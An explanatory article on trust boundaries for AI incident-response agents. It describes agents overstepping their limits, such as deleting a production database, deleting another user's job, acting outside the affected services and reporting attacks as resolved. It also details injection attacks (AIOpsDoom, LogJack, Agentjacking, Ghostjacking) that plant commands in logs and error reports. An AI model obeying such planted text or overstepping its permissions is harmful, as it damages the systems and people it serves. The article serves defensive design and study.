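# Trust boundaries for AI agents in incident response: which logs, tickets and chat messages an agent may act on

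## What an incident-response agent reads and what it can do

An incident-response agent is a large language model that uses tools to investigate an outage or a security alert in a computer system, then proposes or carries out a repair. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Datadog and PagerDuty all sell one. Previously, an on-call engineer did all of this work, searching several monitoring tools for the cause and typing the commands that fixed it. The agent now does the searching and, in some configurations, also runs the commands.

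Nearly everything the agent learns about an incident reaches it as operational text: logs, alerts, build output, tickets, chat messages, comments on code, written procedures and the output of other agents. Programs generate most of this text and colleagues write some of it, but people outside the organisation can insert words into much of it. Whoever designs or reviews such an agent therefore has to decide where to draw the trust boundary, which separates text that may cause an action from text that may only inform one.

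### One alert, from alarm to repair

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) divides the agent's work into activation, analysis and submitting a solution. (AIOps is short for AI for IT operations.) In the paper's example, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had to find a fault in a hotel-booking application. The application ran on Kubernetes, software that spreads a program's many small parts across a group of machines and keeps them running.

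An alert about a high number of 404 errors activated the agent. A web server returns a 404 when someone asks for a page that does not exist. Monitoring software raises such alerts when a count crosses a fixed threshold or a pattern looks unusual. A ticket or a message to a chat bot can also activate an agent. *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a set-up in which an alarm triggers a small program. The program signs the alarm with a secret key and posts it to the agent's webhook, a web address that accepts messages from other software. The signature shows that the alarm came through the customer's own pipeline, but not who supplied the words inside it.

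In the analysis step that followed, the GPT-4o agent listed the running parts of the application, fetched the web server's logs and traces, and used a command shell to inspect the firewall rules. Logs are records of single events, such as an error. Traces follow one request through all the services that handled it. Metrics, which the agent did not need in this run, are measurements over time, such as processor load. Together, these make up telemetry, the data that running systems record about themselves.

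Each of those steps was a tool call. The model outputs a tool's name and arguments, and an ordinary program runs the tool and appends the result to the text that the model processes next. Data that any tool returns can therefore influence the next choice of tool, as Podala Narasimha (2026) notes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a proposal for securing agents on Kubernetes. Because the model selects its steps as it goes, nobody can review the sequence beforehand. Two of the tools in the hotel run could only fetch logs or traces, while the shell accepted any command.

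Finally the agent reported that one service could not connect to port 80 because of a misconfiguration, and that the fix was to correct the port settings. Such a report may go to an engineer or to another agent that has a shell on the affected machine and carries out the repair itself.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning in the service behind Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. The agent posted a diagnosis to the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with competing explanations ruled out and a recommended next step. The on-call engineer replied with one sentence. In that team's deployment, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, which Somarouthu offers as a reason the work suits an agent. Reading data is unlikely to cause accidental damage, but it is also how hostile text reaches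 the agent.

Telemetry alone is rarely enough to resolve an incident. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that slows down after a routine software release. The agent has to look up what changed and who owns it, run a few queries to distinguish the likely causes, and propose a remedy such as switching off the new feature. To do this, it needs records from continuous integration (CI), the system that automatically builds and tests every code change. It also needs tickets, which track the problem and what people have said about it, and runbooks, which are written procedures for handling known faults.

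PagerDuty's *Paige (SRE Agent)* describes an agent, Paige, that retrieves runbooks from document stores such as Confluence and GitHub and analyses new notes as people post them during an incident. Paige also automatically fetches runbook links that it finds in the alert data, so the contents of an alert can determine which document it reads next. Once an incident closes, Paige saves what it observed for use in similar incidents, so a misleading sentence from one incident could affect how it handles later ones.

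Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent to discover and call tools that other programs provide. Dynatrace, a monitoring company, gives the agent in one of its workflows two MCP tools, one to query logs, events, metrics and traces and another to retrieve the details of a problem. An MCP server also supplies a description of each tool in ordinary language, which the model uses to choose when and how to call it. The model therefore reads text from whoever wrote the description before the tool has returned anything.

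### Why the model cannot enforce the boundary

Instructing an agent to treat log lines as evidence and never obey them does not guarantee that it will comply. The model receives the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the request or alert that started the job, and every tool result since then as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a tool result. But the markers are also tokens, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that no component checks.

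Databases had a similar problem, which has largely been solved. Programs once built database commands by pasting a user's input into the text of the command, and attackers learned to type commands into web forms. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the input separately. For instance, the program sends `SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE guest = ?` and supplies the guest's name as a separate value. The database fixes what the command does before it inserts the name, so if someone enters a deletion command as their name, the database only searches for a guest with that name.

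A language model has no separate place for data like the one a database query has for a guest's name. Adding one would not be easy, because the database only compares the name with other names, whereas the model has to interpret a log line. An agent can't diagnose anything unless the logs can change what it does next.

AWS says on its security blog that a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data within a single context window, the stretch of text it processes at once. It advises keeping the agent that directs trusted actions separate from the agent that reads outside content, and giving the second agent read-only access. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, likewise warns that prompts used as a safeguard can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", as quoted by Help Net Security in *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. Podala Narasimha goes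 furthest and asks designers to assume that an attacker already controls every tool call the agent makes, though this is a design argument with no measurements behind it. Newer models resist planted instructions better than older ones did, which may make this assumption look extreme, but they can still obey some, and an attacker who can send requests all day gets many attempts. The ordinary software around the model therefore has to enforce the boundary, through the model's permissions, the programs that run its tools, and the approval step.

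### Principals, planted text and forged logs

A principal is a person or system whose orders the agent should follow, within stated limits. For example, the on-call engineer may be allowed to order a restart but not the deletion of a database, and the alerting system may be allowed to order only an investigation. Security engineers also use "principal" for any identity that can act on a system, including the agent itself. Untrusted text is text that someone without authority over the agent could have written or altered, whatever system delivers it. A company's own log store can therefore deliver untrusted text, even if only employees can log in to it.

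In a prompt injection, an attacker who controls part of a model's input tries to replace the model's task with another. The direct form requires access to the agent's own prompt, because the attacker types the instruction into the chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instruction in material that the agent will read later, and doesn't need any contact with the agent. Kai Greshake and colleagues named the indirect form in a 2023 paper and demonstrated it against applications such as Microsoft's Bing Chat, which read web pages on a user's behalf. An incident-response agent has the same weakness, but an attack could do more damage because the agent may hold credentials for the production systems.

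Log injection is an older attack with a confusingly similar name. An application copies a user's input into its logs without cleaning it, and the attacker uses special characters to forge an entry or cut one short, usually to hide a break-in from investigators. The established defence is to enforce the log format and neutralise those characters. Pasquini and colleagues explain that this does not protect an agent against their method, which leaves the format intact. An outsider sends a faulty request with a hostile sentence in one of the request's fields, and the application correctly logs the request, including the sentence. The record passes a format check because the check does not examine what the sentence means.

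### What current products may do by default

How much harm a planted sentence can do depends on what the agent can do after reading it. Bilal and colleagues sort agents into four levels. Agents at the lowest level only retrieve and summarise, those at the second suggest queries and hypotheses, and those at the third draft a repair and run safety checks on it. At the highest level, a controller makes changes and continuously verifies the results. They define each level by the read-only tools the agent may use, the tools that can change something, and the gates it cannot bypass, such as a policy check or a human approval. Their survey finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much weaker evidence for agents that make changes.

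In practice, incident-response agents either only recommend actions or also take them. An agent that only recommends is safer, but an attacker can still exploit it, and the engineer who reads its recommendation is the last check. Pasquini and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not know whether a human will approve the repair, so they designed their false repairs to resemble common, valid ones.

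Most commercial products can now do both, but their defaults differ. The table shows how they handle infrastructure changes as of late 2026, based on AWS's *What's new* (2026), Microsoft's *Run Modes* and Datadog's *Bits Remediation*.

| Product | Changes to infrastructure by default | Changes without a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent) | Off until the customer enables them | Not available: an operator approves each one |
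| Azure SRE Agent | On, within the permissions the customer grants | The default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks |
| Datadog Bits | Off until a guardrail covers both the action and its target | In preview, on request |

AWS's agent could not change infrastructure until 25 August 2026. Takayama (2026) tested the new feature three days later in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. To turn it on, Takayama registered a role that sets the outer limit of the agent's permissions and enabled agent actions in the settings. The standard role is broad, but for each approved change AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation, and only if the operation is on a list that AWS maintains. In the test, the agent added a missing network route after Takayama clicked Approve, but could not restore a firewall rule because that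 operation was not on the list. The agent also refuses to delete resources, even with the operator's approval. According to AWS's *Document history* (2026), operators have been able to have the agent run a repair plan one stage at a time in chat since 2 December.

A new Azure SRE Agent starts in Review mode, in which it proposes a change and an administrator approves or denies it. But that setting applies only when a response plan or scheduled task has no mode of its own, and both default to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, so a customer must change the default on those response plans to follow its advice. Review mode also covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send email, post to Teams and query outside data sources without approval unless the customer adds a separate policy.

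Permissions are a second check on the changes an agent can make. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two levels, Reader and Privileged, which the customer chooses between when creating the agent. A Reader agent that needs to make a change must ask an administrator to let it use their permissions for that one operation, even during an autonomous response. A Privileged agent on an Autonomous plan is subject to neither check.

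Datadog's basic mode gives the engineer a suggested command to copy and run. In the next mode, the engineer clicks Approve in Datadog or Slack, and the agent runs the action. Datadog's defaults are looser for code than for infrastructure. Once a customer connects the coding tool, the agent drafts fixes automatically, but a person still opens the request to merge them unless the customer has turned on automatic pushing. PagerDuty's documentation mostly describes an agent that makes recommendations, but its product page, *Resolve incidents faster with SRE Agent*, also describes the agent running automations the customer has approved.

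In older documentation, AWS lists as a safeguard against prompt injection that the agent's tools cannot change resources, except to open tickets and support cases. That describes the product before August 2026, so customers who have since enabled changes cannot rely on it. On the same page, AWS makes customers responsible for ensuring that every connected data source holds trusted data that is unlikely to contain an injection attempt. The logs of a public website cannot meet that condition, because they record what strangers send to the site.

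## How agents come to run commands they only read about

An incident-response agent can run a command just because it appeared in something the agent read. Sometimes an attacker planted the command. Engineers also write commands into tickets, logs and runbooks for legitimate reasons, such as recording how they fixed last month's outage, and an agent may run one in a situation where it does harm. A filter that searches for hostile text cannot catch the engineers' commands, because they aren't hostile.

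### Harmless text and harmful commands

Suppose a closed incident report quotes the command an engineer used to widen a broken service's permissions. A teammate who reads the report later understands that the work is finished. An agent investigating a similar fault may take the command as the next step of its own repair and widen the permissions again. A command looks the same in a record of past work, a procedure for future work and a direct order, so the agent has to infer from context which one it is reading. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) describes this as the difference between treating operational text as information and treating it as instructions, and warns that an agent that runs every command it reads in a log is dangerous even without an attacker.

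An incident-response agent shouldn't be told to ignore all instructions in the material it reads, because it needs to follow some of them, such as the steps in a runbook. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an agent also acts on instructions found in data when it learns from a web page how to use a programming interface, or follows a link there. The system therefore needs a way to find the instructions in a text and decide which ones the agent should follow. Even if instructions were perfectly separated from data, false data could still end up in a tool's arguments. For example, a log line that names the wrong server could direct an otherwise legitimate restart at a healthy machine.

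A command that is right for one environment can also be destructive in another. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a developer's July 2026 account of an agent running Claude Opus 5. The agent was repairing the structure of a personal project's database using Prisma, a database tool that needs a disposable "shadow" database for some comparisons. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address instead of the disposable one's, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer, who had given the agent access to production, later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

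Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* would class this as an honest mistake, in which an agent misjudges how far an action will reach, for instance by assuming that a shared resource is a test one. It distinguishes this from overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user told Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

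Documents also go out of date. In one of several outages on Amazon's retail site in early 2026, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon maintains that the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let one user's error spread further than it should have. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had at first listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was removed before the meeting to discuss them. On either account, the engineer had a chance to question the advice before acting on it, and that chance would be lost if an agent had permission to make the change itself.

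In tests that give them the opportunity, agents often do damage without an attacker. In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 716 tasks in sandboxed software projects and checked what each model had done by the end. They excluded runs in which a model failed to do the job or refused needlessly. When instructions were planted in project files or tool output, models took or recommended a harmful action in 70.1% of the remaining runs. In tasks with no attacker, but with both a safe and a risky way to do the work, the rate was 68.3%. The rate was highest, 82.5%, when the request sounded reasonable but something in the project, such as a README file or a production setting, showed that it was unsafe. Every task contained a trap, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. The three groups used different tasks, so the difference between the first two rates doesn't measure how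 much an attacker adds to the risk.

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to incident response. They put agents in charge of a live application on Kubernetes while about sixty faults arrived over an hour, and measured the share of each agent's repair actions that fell outside the services affected by the incident. The share was 34.9% for a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, and zero for Claude Code on the same model. Neither agent fixed any fault while the fault was active, so the simple agent's actions outside the affected services didn't bring it more successful repairs. No agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets.

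### LogJack's test of planted and harmless text

Neither of those benchmarks isolates the effect of a command written in a log. LogJack does, and it includes harmless logs for comparison. Shah wrote 42 test items, which the study calls payloads, and stored them in real AWS resources among realistic surrounding text. They fall into five categories:

- 17 entries in CloudWatch, where AWS customers keep application logs
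- 8 error reports in Parameter Store, which normally holds configuration values
- 8 pieces of build output
- 6 logs from Lambda, which runs short programs on demand
- 3 events from CloudTrail, the record of who did what in an AWS account

Of the 42 items, 32 contain a planted command. Six of those commands would let an outsider run code on the machine, and the other 26 would widen permissions, copy data out, change configuration or create resources. Some of the planted text is conspicuous, with words like "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", some imitates ordinary operational writing and cites invented runbook numbers, and some splits the command across lines or hides it in structured data. The remaining ten items are controls, which contain realistic errors but no attack. They include reports of resolved incidents that list repairs already made, which test whether a model would repeat them.

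The agent had three tools for reading this material and two for acting, one for AWS commands and one for shell commands. The test program intercepted every command before it could run, and ended the session at the first one it classed as dangerous. Shah used three versions of the system prompt:

- The active prompt described a debugging assistant that could run commands to investigate and fix issues.
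- The passive prompt added that the assistant should report its findings and not execute any fixes.
- The encouraged prompt told the assistant that it must use its tools, and that it should execute a fix directly once it had identified one.

Eight models saw each item five times under each prompt, which gives 160 attack trials and 50 control trials per model and prompt.

Shah reports two rates for the attack trials. The hijack rate is the share of trials in which the first dangerous command matches the planted one word for word. The influence rate is the share in which the model produced any dangerous command, including one it composed itself. For the active prompt, the table gives both rates, the number of attack trials in which the model detected the injection, and how many control trials produced a dangerous command. It also gives the hijack rate under the passive prompt.

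| Model | Hijack rate, active | Influence rate, active | Injection detected, active | Hijack rate, passive | Dangerous command on harmless text, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0 of 160 | 30.0% | 22 of 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 10 of 160 | 1.9% | 1 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 15 of 160 | 0% | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 14 of 160 | 0.6% | 0 of 50 |
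| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 16 of 160 | 0% | 2 of 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 34 of 160 | 0% | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 128 of 160 | 0.6% | 9 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 115 of 160 | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The hijack rate alone would make several of these models look safer than they were. Devstral copied the planted command in fewer than one in six trials, but issued some dangerous command in more than half. A model doesn't count as hijacked if it changes one argument of the planted command, although the result for the company could be just as bad. It also doesn't count if it starts with a dangerous command of its own, because the session ends before it can reach the planted one.

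Six of the eight models issued at least one command that would let an outsider run code. Llama and Gemini each did so in 29 of 30 trials under the active prompt. The two Claude models never did under any of the three prompts.

In the control trials, which had no attacker, Llama issued dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 9 of 50. Opus did so slightly more often on harmless text (18%) than on hostile text (15.6%), so its influence rate is not evidence that the attacks made it more dangerous. Sonnet 4.6's rate was 0% on harmless text and 19.4% under attack. A designer who looked only at the attack results would rank the two models as similar and miss that Opus also issued dangerous commands on harmless text.

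The control figures come from only ten items, so all nine of Opus's dangerous commands could have come from as few as two of them. Shah also does not distinguish between commands that a model copied from a resolved incident and commands it came up with after reading an ordinary error. The totals therefore show that models act dangerously on harmless operational text, but not how often they do so by repeating an old repair.

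### Detecting an injection without resisting it

Opus detected the injection in 80% of its attack trials and Sonnet in 72%, but Opus still issued dangerous commands in 25 trials and Sonnet in 31. Sonnet's were all investigation and repair commands that it composed itself after reading the hostile text, and none was the planted command. Shah concludes that detecting an injection and resisting it are separate abilities.

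These totals alone don't prove that detecting an injection and avoiding its command are separate abilities. Sonnet failed to detect the injection in 45 trials, so all 31 of its dangerous commands could have come from those trials. Opus's 25 dangerous commands could likewise all have come from its 32 undetected injections. Devstral and GPT-4o provide better evidence. They detected almost equally few injections (16 and 15), yet GPT-4o's hijack rate was more than three times as high as Devstral's. Devstral must have avoided most of the planted commands for some reason other than recognising an attack.

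Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a payload as suspicious but still helped with the attack. It removed the web address to which the command would have sent data, then issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting in Parameter Store. Shah calls this behaviour "sanitize and execute". The model treated the web address as the whole attack, but nobody with authority had asked for the setting change either, so removing the address did not give the model a reason to run the rest of the command.

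*CONTRA* (2026), a study of user-configurable personal agents, describes a similar failure in another agent, which retrieved a warning during its work, disregarded it and ran the unsafe command anyway. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 caused harm least often, but when they did, they were more likely than the other models to recognise the risk afterwards. This happened in 9.0% of Opus's harmful runs and 7.4% of GPT-5.4's.

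One reason for the gap is that detecting an attack changes nothing outside the model. In LogJack, a model that had flagged an injection still had the same task and tools, and no program blocked its next command. Another reason is that a model can recognise that an action is dangerous but wrongly conclude that the user authorised it. Anthropic found this in a separate model that it uses to check Claude Code's actions, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' output. The checker let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed code change), and the checker took this as consent to overwrite the code's history.

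### Why agents treat logs as orders

The system prompt strongly affects how often models run planted commands. LogJack's passive prompt differs from its active prompt only in telling the model to report findings and leave fixes alone, yet it cut GPT-4o's hijack rate from 52.5% to zero and Gemini's from 53.8% to 1.9%. This is probably because a model with permission to fix things looks for a fix, and the planted text offers one that is ready to run. In the control trials, the passive prompt eliminated dangerous commands for every model. Llama still copied the planted command in 30% of attack trials under that prompt, so a general readiness to make repairs doesn't fully explain why the attacks worked on it.

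Urging a model more strongly to act did not always make it run more dangerous commands. For the six payloads that would let an outsider run code, the encouraged prompt raised the number of trials in which GPT-4o ran the command from 22 to 28 of 30, but lowered Llama's from 29 to 19. On harmless text, Devstral went from 2 to 6 dangerous commands in 50 trials, Llama fell from 22 to 14 and Opus stayed at 9. A designer therefore can't predict a model's response from the prompt's wording alone, and has to test the two together.

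The form of the planted text probably also affects whether an agent runs the command. One LogJack payload is a log entry that reports a permission error, cites a standard operating procedure by number, and gives a command that would supposedly restore access. The command would actually attach a powerful set of permissions to a production role. GPT-4o followed this payload in all five trials and the one marked "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" in none. The two payloads also differ in other wording, so the result suggests that the citation matters but does not isolate its effect. In all five of its trials, Devstral issued a planted command that widened permissions, which it justified with the words "The resolution is documented in the logs". A model's stated reason is not always why it acted, but this one matches what the planted text was meant to achieve.

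Planted commands work because they look like real operational writing. Engineers write runbooks for readers to carry out, and companies build debugging agents to carry out those steps. A timestamp, a service name and a procedure number make a planted command look routine, and the same formatting hid nearly every payload from the commercial filters that Shah tried. An agent that checked whether the cited procedure existed would have caught the invented ones, but not a genuine procedure that had gone out of date.

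The way a job starts may also contribute. An engineer who asks an agent for help is there to answer questions, but an alert can start an agent at night with nobody in the conversation. In the tests reported in *CONTRA*, runs triggered automatically by a "heartbeat" were more likely to end in harmful actions than direct requests from a user. During those runs, the agent was generally reluctant to ask the user for confirmation. The study tested personal assistants, not agents responding to outages, but an agent started by an alert has the same reasons to proceed alone.

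### How far the results carry over

Shah tested the models on 9 and 10 April 2026 and lists several limits. The test program intercepted the commands, so the results show what the models tried to do, not what damage would have followed. Shah used simple, unvalidated text patterns to classify commands as dangerous, so the influence rates and control results are less certain than the hijack rates, which also require an exact match with the planted text. Shah wrote all the payloads by hand, and running each one five times did not add variety.

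The action tools also accepted any command, and Shah tested no commercial incident-response agent. Shah regards the results as an upper bound on the harm an attack could do through an agent with narrower tools. Attacks could succeed more often than they did in these trials, however, because a determined attacker could write better payloads. Sonnet was hijacked in none of its 160 trials, but that result is still compatible with a true hijack rate of up to 2.3% on this kind of payload.

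According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, researchers at the security company Tenet planted text in a web firewall's logs in an August 2026 demonstration, disguising it as a security scanner's finding. The attack succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the model with no hijacks in LogJack. The two figures measure different things, since Tenet counted successful attacks and Shah counted exact copies of a command. Tenet also sells protection against attacks like this one. Still, the result is a strong reason not to assume that a model's score on one set of payloads will hold for others.

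Newer models are better at resisting planted instructions in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks, most of them unrelated to logs. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. The success rate after 15 attempts was between 24% and 53% for most other developers' models in the comparison, and 9.2% for the best of those developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

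Those attacks were fixed in advance, but Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker that it had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. With 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of the 40. When Anthropic added probes that scan tool results for injected instructions, the number fell to 18. Without probes, the attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, in only 7 scenarios, so a more capable model is not necessarily harder to hijack. Both of Gray Swan's tests measure only attacks, so they don't show whether Fable 5.1 would repeat a command from a closed incident report, which LogJack's controls were designed to check.

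## Logs, alerts and error reports: who can write into them

Anyone who can visit a company's website can put words into its logs, without an account or a break-in, because the web server records parts of every request and the visitor's software composes the request. Before letting a log entry cause an action, a designer therefore has to ask who chose the words in each field, since it was often someone outside the company.

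### Fields that an outsider can fill

The table lists the main fields that outsiders control, according to Pasquini and colleagues and to *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), a study of language models that read security logs.

| Field | What it normally holds | How an outsider chooses the words |
|---|---|---|
| Requested path | The address of a page on the site | Asks for a page that does not exist, with a sentence as its name |
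| User-Agent | The name and version of the visitor's browser | Sends any text, since the visitor's software supplies the value |
| Referer | The address of the page the visitor came from | Sends any text, for the same reason |
| Username | The account someone tried to log in to or look up | Enters a sentence instead of a name |
| Form values and parameters | An item number or a search term | Submits a sentence instead of the expected value |
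| DNS query | A domain name that a machine tried to find | Looks up a name that contains the text |
| Exception message | A program's description of what went wrong | Submits a value that causes an error, which the program then quotes |

Some fields are much harder to abuse. An outsider can influence the IP address in a log entry, but its fixed format leaves no room for a sentence. Metrics are mostly numbers, which an outsider can raise by causing errors but can't easily turn into instructions.

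Exception messages are easy to overlook because the company's own code writes them. Pasquini and colleagues tested a social network application that let a visitor ask to follow another user. When the researchers asked to follow someone who didn't exist, the account lookup code logged a warning that quoted the false username in full. A designer who distrusted only the web server's log would have let that entry through.

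Error records contain more text from outsiders than records of other events do. Engineers need to know exactly what caused a fault to reproduce it, so well-designed applications record the offending value. A burst of 404 errors leaves a list of requested addresses and browser names, and failed logins leave a list of usernames for the security team to check. Better error logging therefore gives an outsider more places to write. Incident-response agents also look for errors, and enough of them will trigger the alert that starts the agent.

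Storing this text in a reputable monitoring platform doesn't make it any safer. The platform controls which employees can read an entry but not who wrote it, and it stores a stranger's wording unchanged.

### AIOpsDoom: a false diagnosis in the logs

Pasquini and colleagues automated this kind of attack in a tool called AIOpsDoom, which needs no inside knowledge of its target. The tool explores the public site to find what visitors can do, then sends faulty requests with planted text in the fields it can alter. On the social network, 120 requests left the text in 29 telemetry records. The researchers had set an alert to fire at more than 100 failed requests within a minute. The tool's own traffic was enough to trigger the alert and start the investigation in which the planted text served as evidence.

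The planted text explains the errors the agent is about to investigate, then recommends a matching repair. In one example, it gave an outdated web server as the cause of the 404 errors and recommended an upgrade from a software source the attacker controlled. The other false repairs were reverting to a version with a known security hole and weakening a security setting.

The researchers ran five trials of each of the 36 combinations of the three false repairs, three applications, two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. One agent design, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and tool calls, while the other, Flash, also supervises its own workflow and learns from past failures. The attack counted as successful if the agent's final repair matched the planted one, as judged by another model, o4-mini. The researchers checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found no mistakes.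 The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials.

| What varied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| False repair | Older version 93%, attacker's software source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

The paper's breakdown of failures lists 20 failed runs, 13 of them on the hotel application, which would mean slightly lower rates of 89% overall and 78% for the hotel application.

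Most of the difference between applications came from what each one records. In the hotel application, the only telemetry outsiders could write to was traces containing requested web addresses. Web addresses replace spaces and punctuation with codes, which garbled the planted text, and in six of the 13 failed attacks the agent ignored the text or followed it only in part. The online shop produced so much other telemetry that in four of its five failed attacks the planted text never reached the agent. An attacker who kept trying could get past both the garbling and the volume of telemetry.

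Stock injection phrases failed in every run. The researchers took ten well-known ones from public sources, attached the same kind of malicious repair to each, and used the same tool to deliver them to the ReAct agent running GPT-4o on the social network. This was the easiest target in the main experiment, and they had switched off the model's external safeguards. They ran each phrase three times. In 54% of runs the agent reported that someone was trying to attack the application, and in 43% it ignored the text and diagnosed something else. With so few runs, the true success rate could be as high as about 12%, which is still far below the 90% or more for the plausible diagnoses.

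The difference is probably that a stock phrase is an order to abandon the task, which looks out of place in an error log and which developers have trained models to refuse. AIOpsDoom's text helps the agent finish its existing task by supplying both a cause and a repair. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking". In reward hacking, an agent normally finds a shortcut that technically meets its goal without achieving the intended result, but here the attacker supplies the shortcut. The agents even strengthened some false diagnoses by adding true details about the system.

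A false diagnosis can consist entirely of statements about the system and propose a routine repair, so a filter that looks for instructions to the model can miss it. Even if the agent can't make changes, a false diagnosis can send the on-call engineer to the wrong service while the real fault continues.

The applications in the experiment had no real fault, which made the attack easier because the agent never had to choose between the planted explanation and a true one. Both models are also old by now, and GPT-4.1 already resisted more often than GPT-4o. The same researchers built AIOpsShield, a filter that replaces text written by outsiders before the agent reads it, and it stopped every attack in the set.

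### Agentjacking: error reports through a public key

Outsiders can send some platforms reports of errors that never happened. Sentry, which collects error reports from running software, lets a web page report crashes from the visitor's browser. To do this, the page contains a key called a Data Source Name, which anyone can read in the page's source code.

Sentry tells customers in *Data Source Name (DSN)* that DSN keys are safe to make public because they allow someone to send new events but not to read any data, though it acknowledges a risk that people will abuse them. Its support article *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability* says "this is not considered a security vulnerability". That was sensible while only people read the reports, because a fake one would do little more than waste an engineer's time. If an agent that can run commands reads them, an attacker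 may need only permission to write.

Tenet, the security company behind the August firewall-log demonstration, had already shown this in June 2026 with an attack it named Agentjacking. *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (Tenet Security, 2026) describes how an attacker uses the public key to send Sentry a false error report. The report includes a "Resolution" section that looks like Sentry's own guidance and contains a command. When a developer later asks a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the command with the developer's permissions. In the tests, the command installed a package that Tenet controlled. A malicious package could have stolen cloud keys and the credentials for private code.

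Press accounts of Agentjacking give several numbers, which measure different things:

- **2,388 organisations** had keys that Tenet found in public and that would accept a false report. Tenet did not show that all of them used an agent that could run commands, so this is not a count of victims.
- **More than 100** is how many agents acted on the reports, in Tenet's own post. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, agents at more than 100 organisations ran the test code, one of them a Fortune 100 company worth about $250 billion.
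- **85%** is the success rate. The Hacker News (2026) attaches it to tests against more than 100 organisations, whereas The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attaches it to controlled tests of Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex.

These figures are not quite consistent. If Tenet tested about 100 organisations and succeeded at 85% of them, about 85 ran the code. For more than 100 to have run it at that rate, Tenet must have tested about 120 or more. The Next Web's version is more likely, because Tenet could see when its package ran on a stranger's machine, but probably not when a stranger's agent read the report and did nothing. It would have needed its own test set-ups to calculate a rate. The safest conclusion is that the attack worked on agents at many real companies, but the share of exposed companies at which it would work is unknown.

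Tenet also told the agents to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the command. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, told TechSpective (2026) that once an agent has found what looks like a real problem, it treats the planted repair as the result of its own investigation, so a warning about outside data never seems to apply. This explanation fits the AIOpsDoom results, although in both cases it is an interpretation of what the agents did.

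### Ghostjacking: blocked requests and borrowed authority

Tenet presented a broader version, Ghostjacking, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas on 9 August 2026. It covered Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors and filters out hostile requests.

In the Cloudflare attack, the firewall blocks a bad request and logs it word for word, including text that the attacker placed in the User-Agent field. When someone asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent mistakes the text for a security scanner's finding and tries to resolve it. In the demonstration that SC Media describes, a Cursor agent changed the company's DNS records, which direct web and email traffic to the right servers, so that the traffic could go to the attacker. It could do this because it had one tool for reading the logs and another for changing Cloudflare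 settings. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent then reports the issue as resolved.

Tenet describes its 90% success rate against Claude Code as "9 times out of 10". If that means nine successes in ten trials, the true rate could be as low as 56%.

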